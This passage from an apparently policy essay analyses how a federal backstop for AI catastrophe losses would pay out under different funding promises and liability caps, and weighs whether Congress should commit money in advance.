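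The letter looks the most generous but pays nothing, because the official had no power to sign it. The statute that is subject to appropriations also pays nothing at first, but nobody has broken the law and Congress has endorsed the program in advance. In either case, Congress could vote the full $85 billion or refuse. The clause limited to available funds is enforceable, but it would use up the agency's remaining money to cover less than half of one percent of the total loss.

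Under the fourth promise, who bears the unpaid $25 billion depends on whether Congress has capped the developer's liability as well as the government's. If it has not, and the developer has $10 billion in assets, victims might recover that too, which would leave them $15 billion short and the developer bankrupt. If Congress has capped the developer's liability at $75 billion, the developer keeps its $10 billion and the victims lose the whole $25 billion.

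The definition of an event can matter just as much. If the same damage counted as two events of $50 billion each, and the private layer paid in full for both, private sources would provide $30 billion and the government $70 billion. Victims would recover everything, but the Treasury would pay $10 billion more and the industry $15 billion more.

### Whether Congress should commit the money in advance

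The $60 billion is dependable only because Congress gave up its chance to vote, after the disaster, on whether to provide it. People who study AI insurance disagree about whether that certainty is worth Congress's loss of control over the money.

Trout and colleagues argue that the government will end up paying something even if it makes no commitment in advance. It cannot credibly threaten to leave victims without help or let an essential industry collapse, so companies already take risks partly at taxpayers' expense. By committing before a catastrophe, when it has far more to bargain with than it would afterward, the government can demand security measures, openness and fees in exchange.

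They also worry about the damage uncertainty does to everyone else. By their estimate, the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, only $56 billion of it from lost lives and property. They attribute much of the rest to fear, and say the sudden withdrawal of terrorism insurance made things worse. In their worst case, an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars, though that figure is speculative. A federal indemnity would not stop people from fearing AI, but it could keep some insurers and lenders from withdrawing all at once.

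The first argument for having Congress vote on compensation after a catastrophe is fairness. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation may put losses on the public while companies keep the profits, and may encourage governments to compete by weakening their rules. It finds far less scholarly support for fully state-funded schemes, except where the government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A standing indemnity also pays only people who can prove someone was legally liable. By voting afterward, Congress can help victims who cannot prove this and put hospitals and power lines ahead of claims for lost profits.

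Congress might also create a program nobody needs. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already cover some AI liability and a specialist market is growing as cyber insurance did. They are probably right about ordinary claims. The comparison with cyber insurance is less reassuring about catastrophes, since they value the entire American cyber insurance business at $16.6 billion, about a sixth of the loss in the table.

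CSIS is too optimistic in answering that an unnecessary backstop would never trigger and so would cost nothing. A developer that knows the government will cover its worst losses may take more risks from the day it signs, even if no claim ever follows. Trout and colleagues themselves cite evidence that the terrorism program, which they call a "straight subsidy," has had this effect. Fees based on accurate risk estimates would reduce the problem, but the experts' estimates might be wrong by a factor of fifty.

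The argument for committing some money in advance is still stronger, mainly because a bailout vote is likely anyway and would come without safety conditions. But it does not justify an unlimited commitment. A maximum of $60 billion lets Congress decide on the last $25 billion after it has seen who was hurt and how the developer behaved. A large private layer makes the industry bear the first losses.

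CSIS's advice to introduce the program in stages is sensible while there is so little data. But if Congress authorized $60 billion now and left the appropriation for later, developers could advertise federal protection that no one could collect. Congress would do better to start with a maximum of $10 billion, fund it fully, and raise it by later votes. In the $100 billion example, victims would receive $10 billion more under the smaller, funded promise than under the larger, unfunded one.
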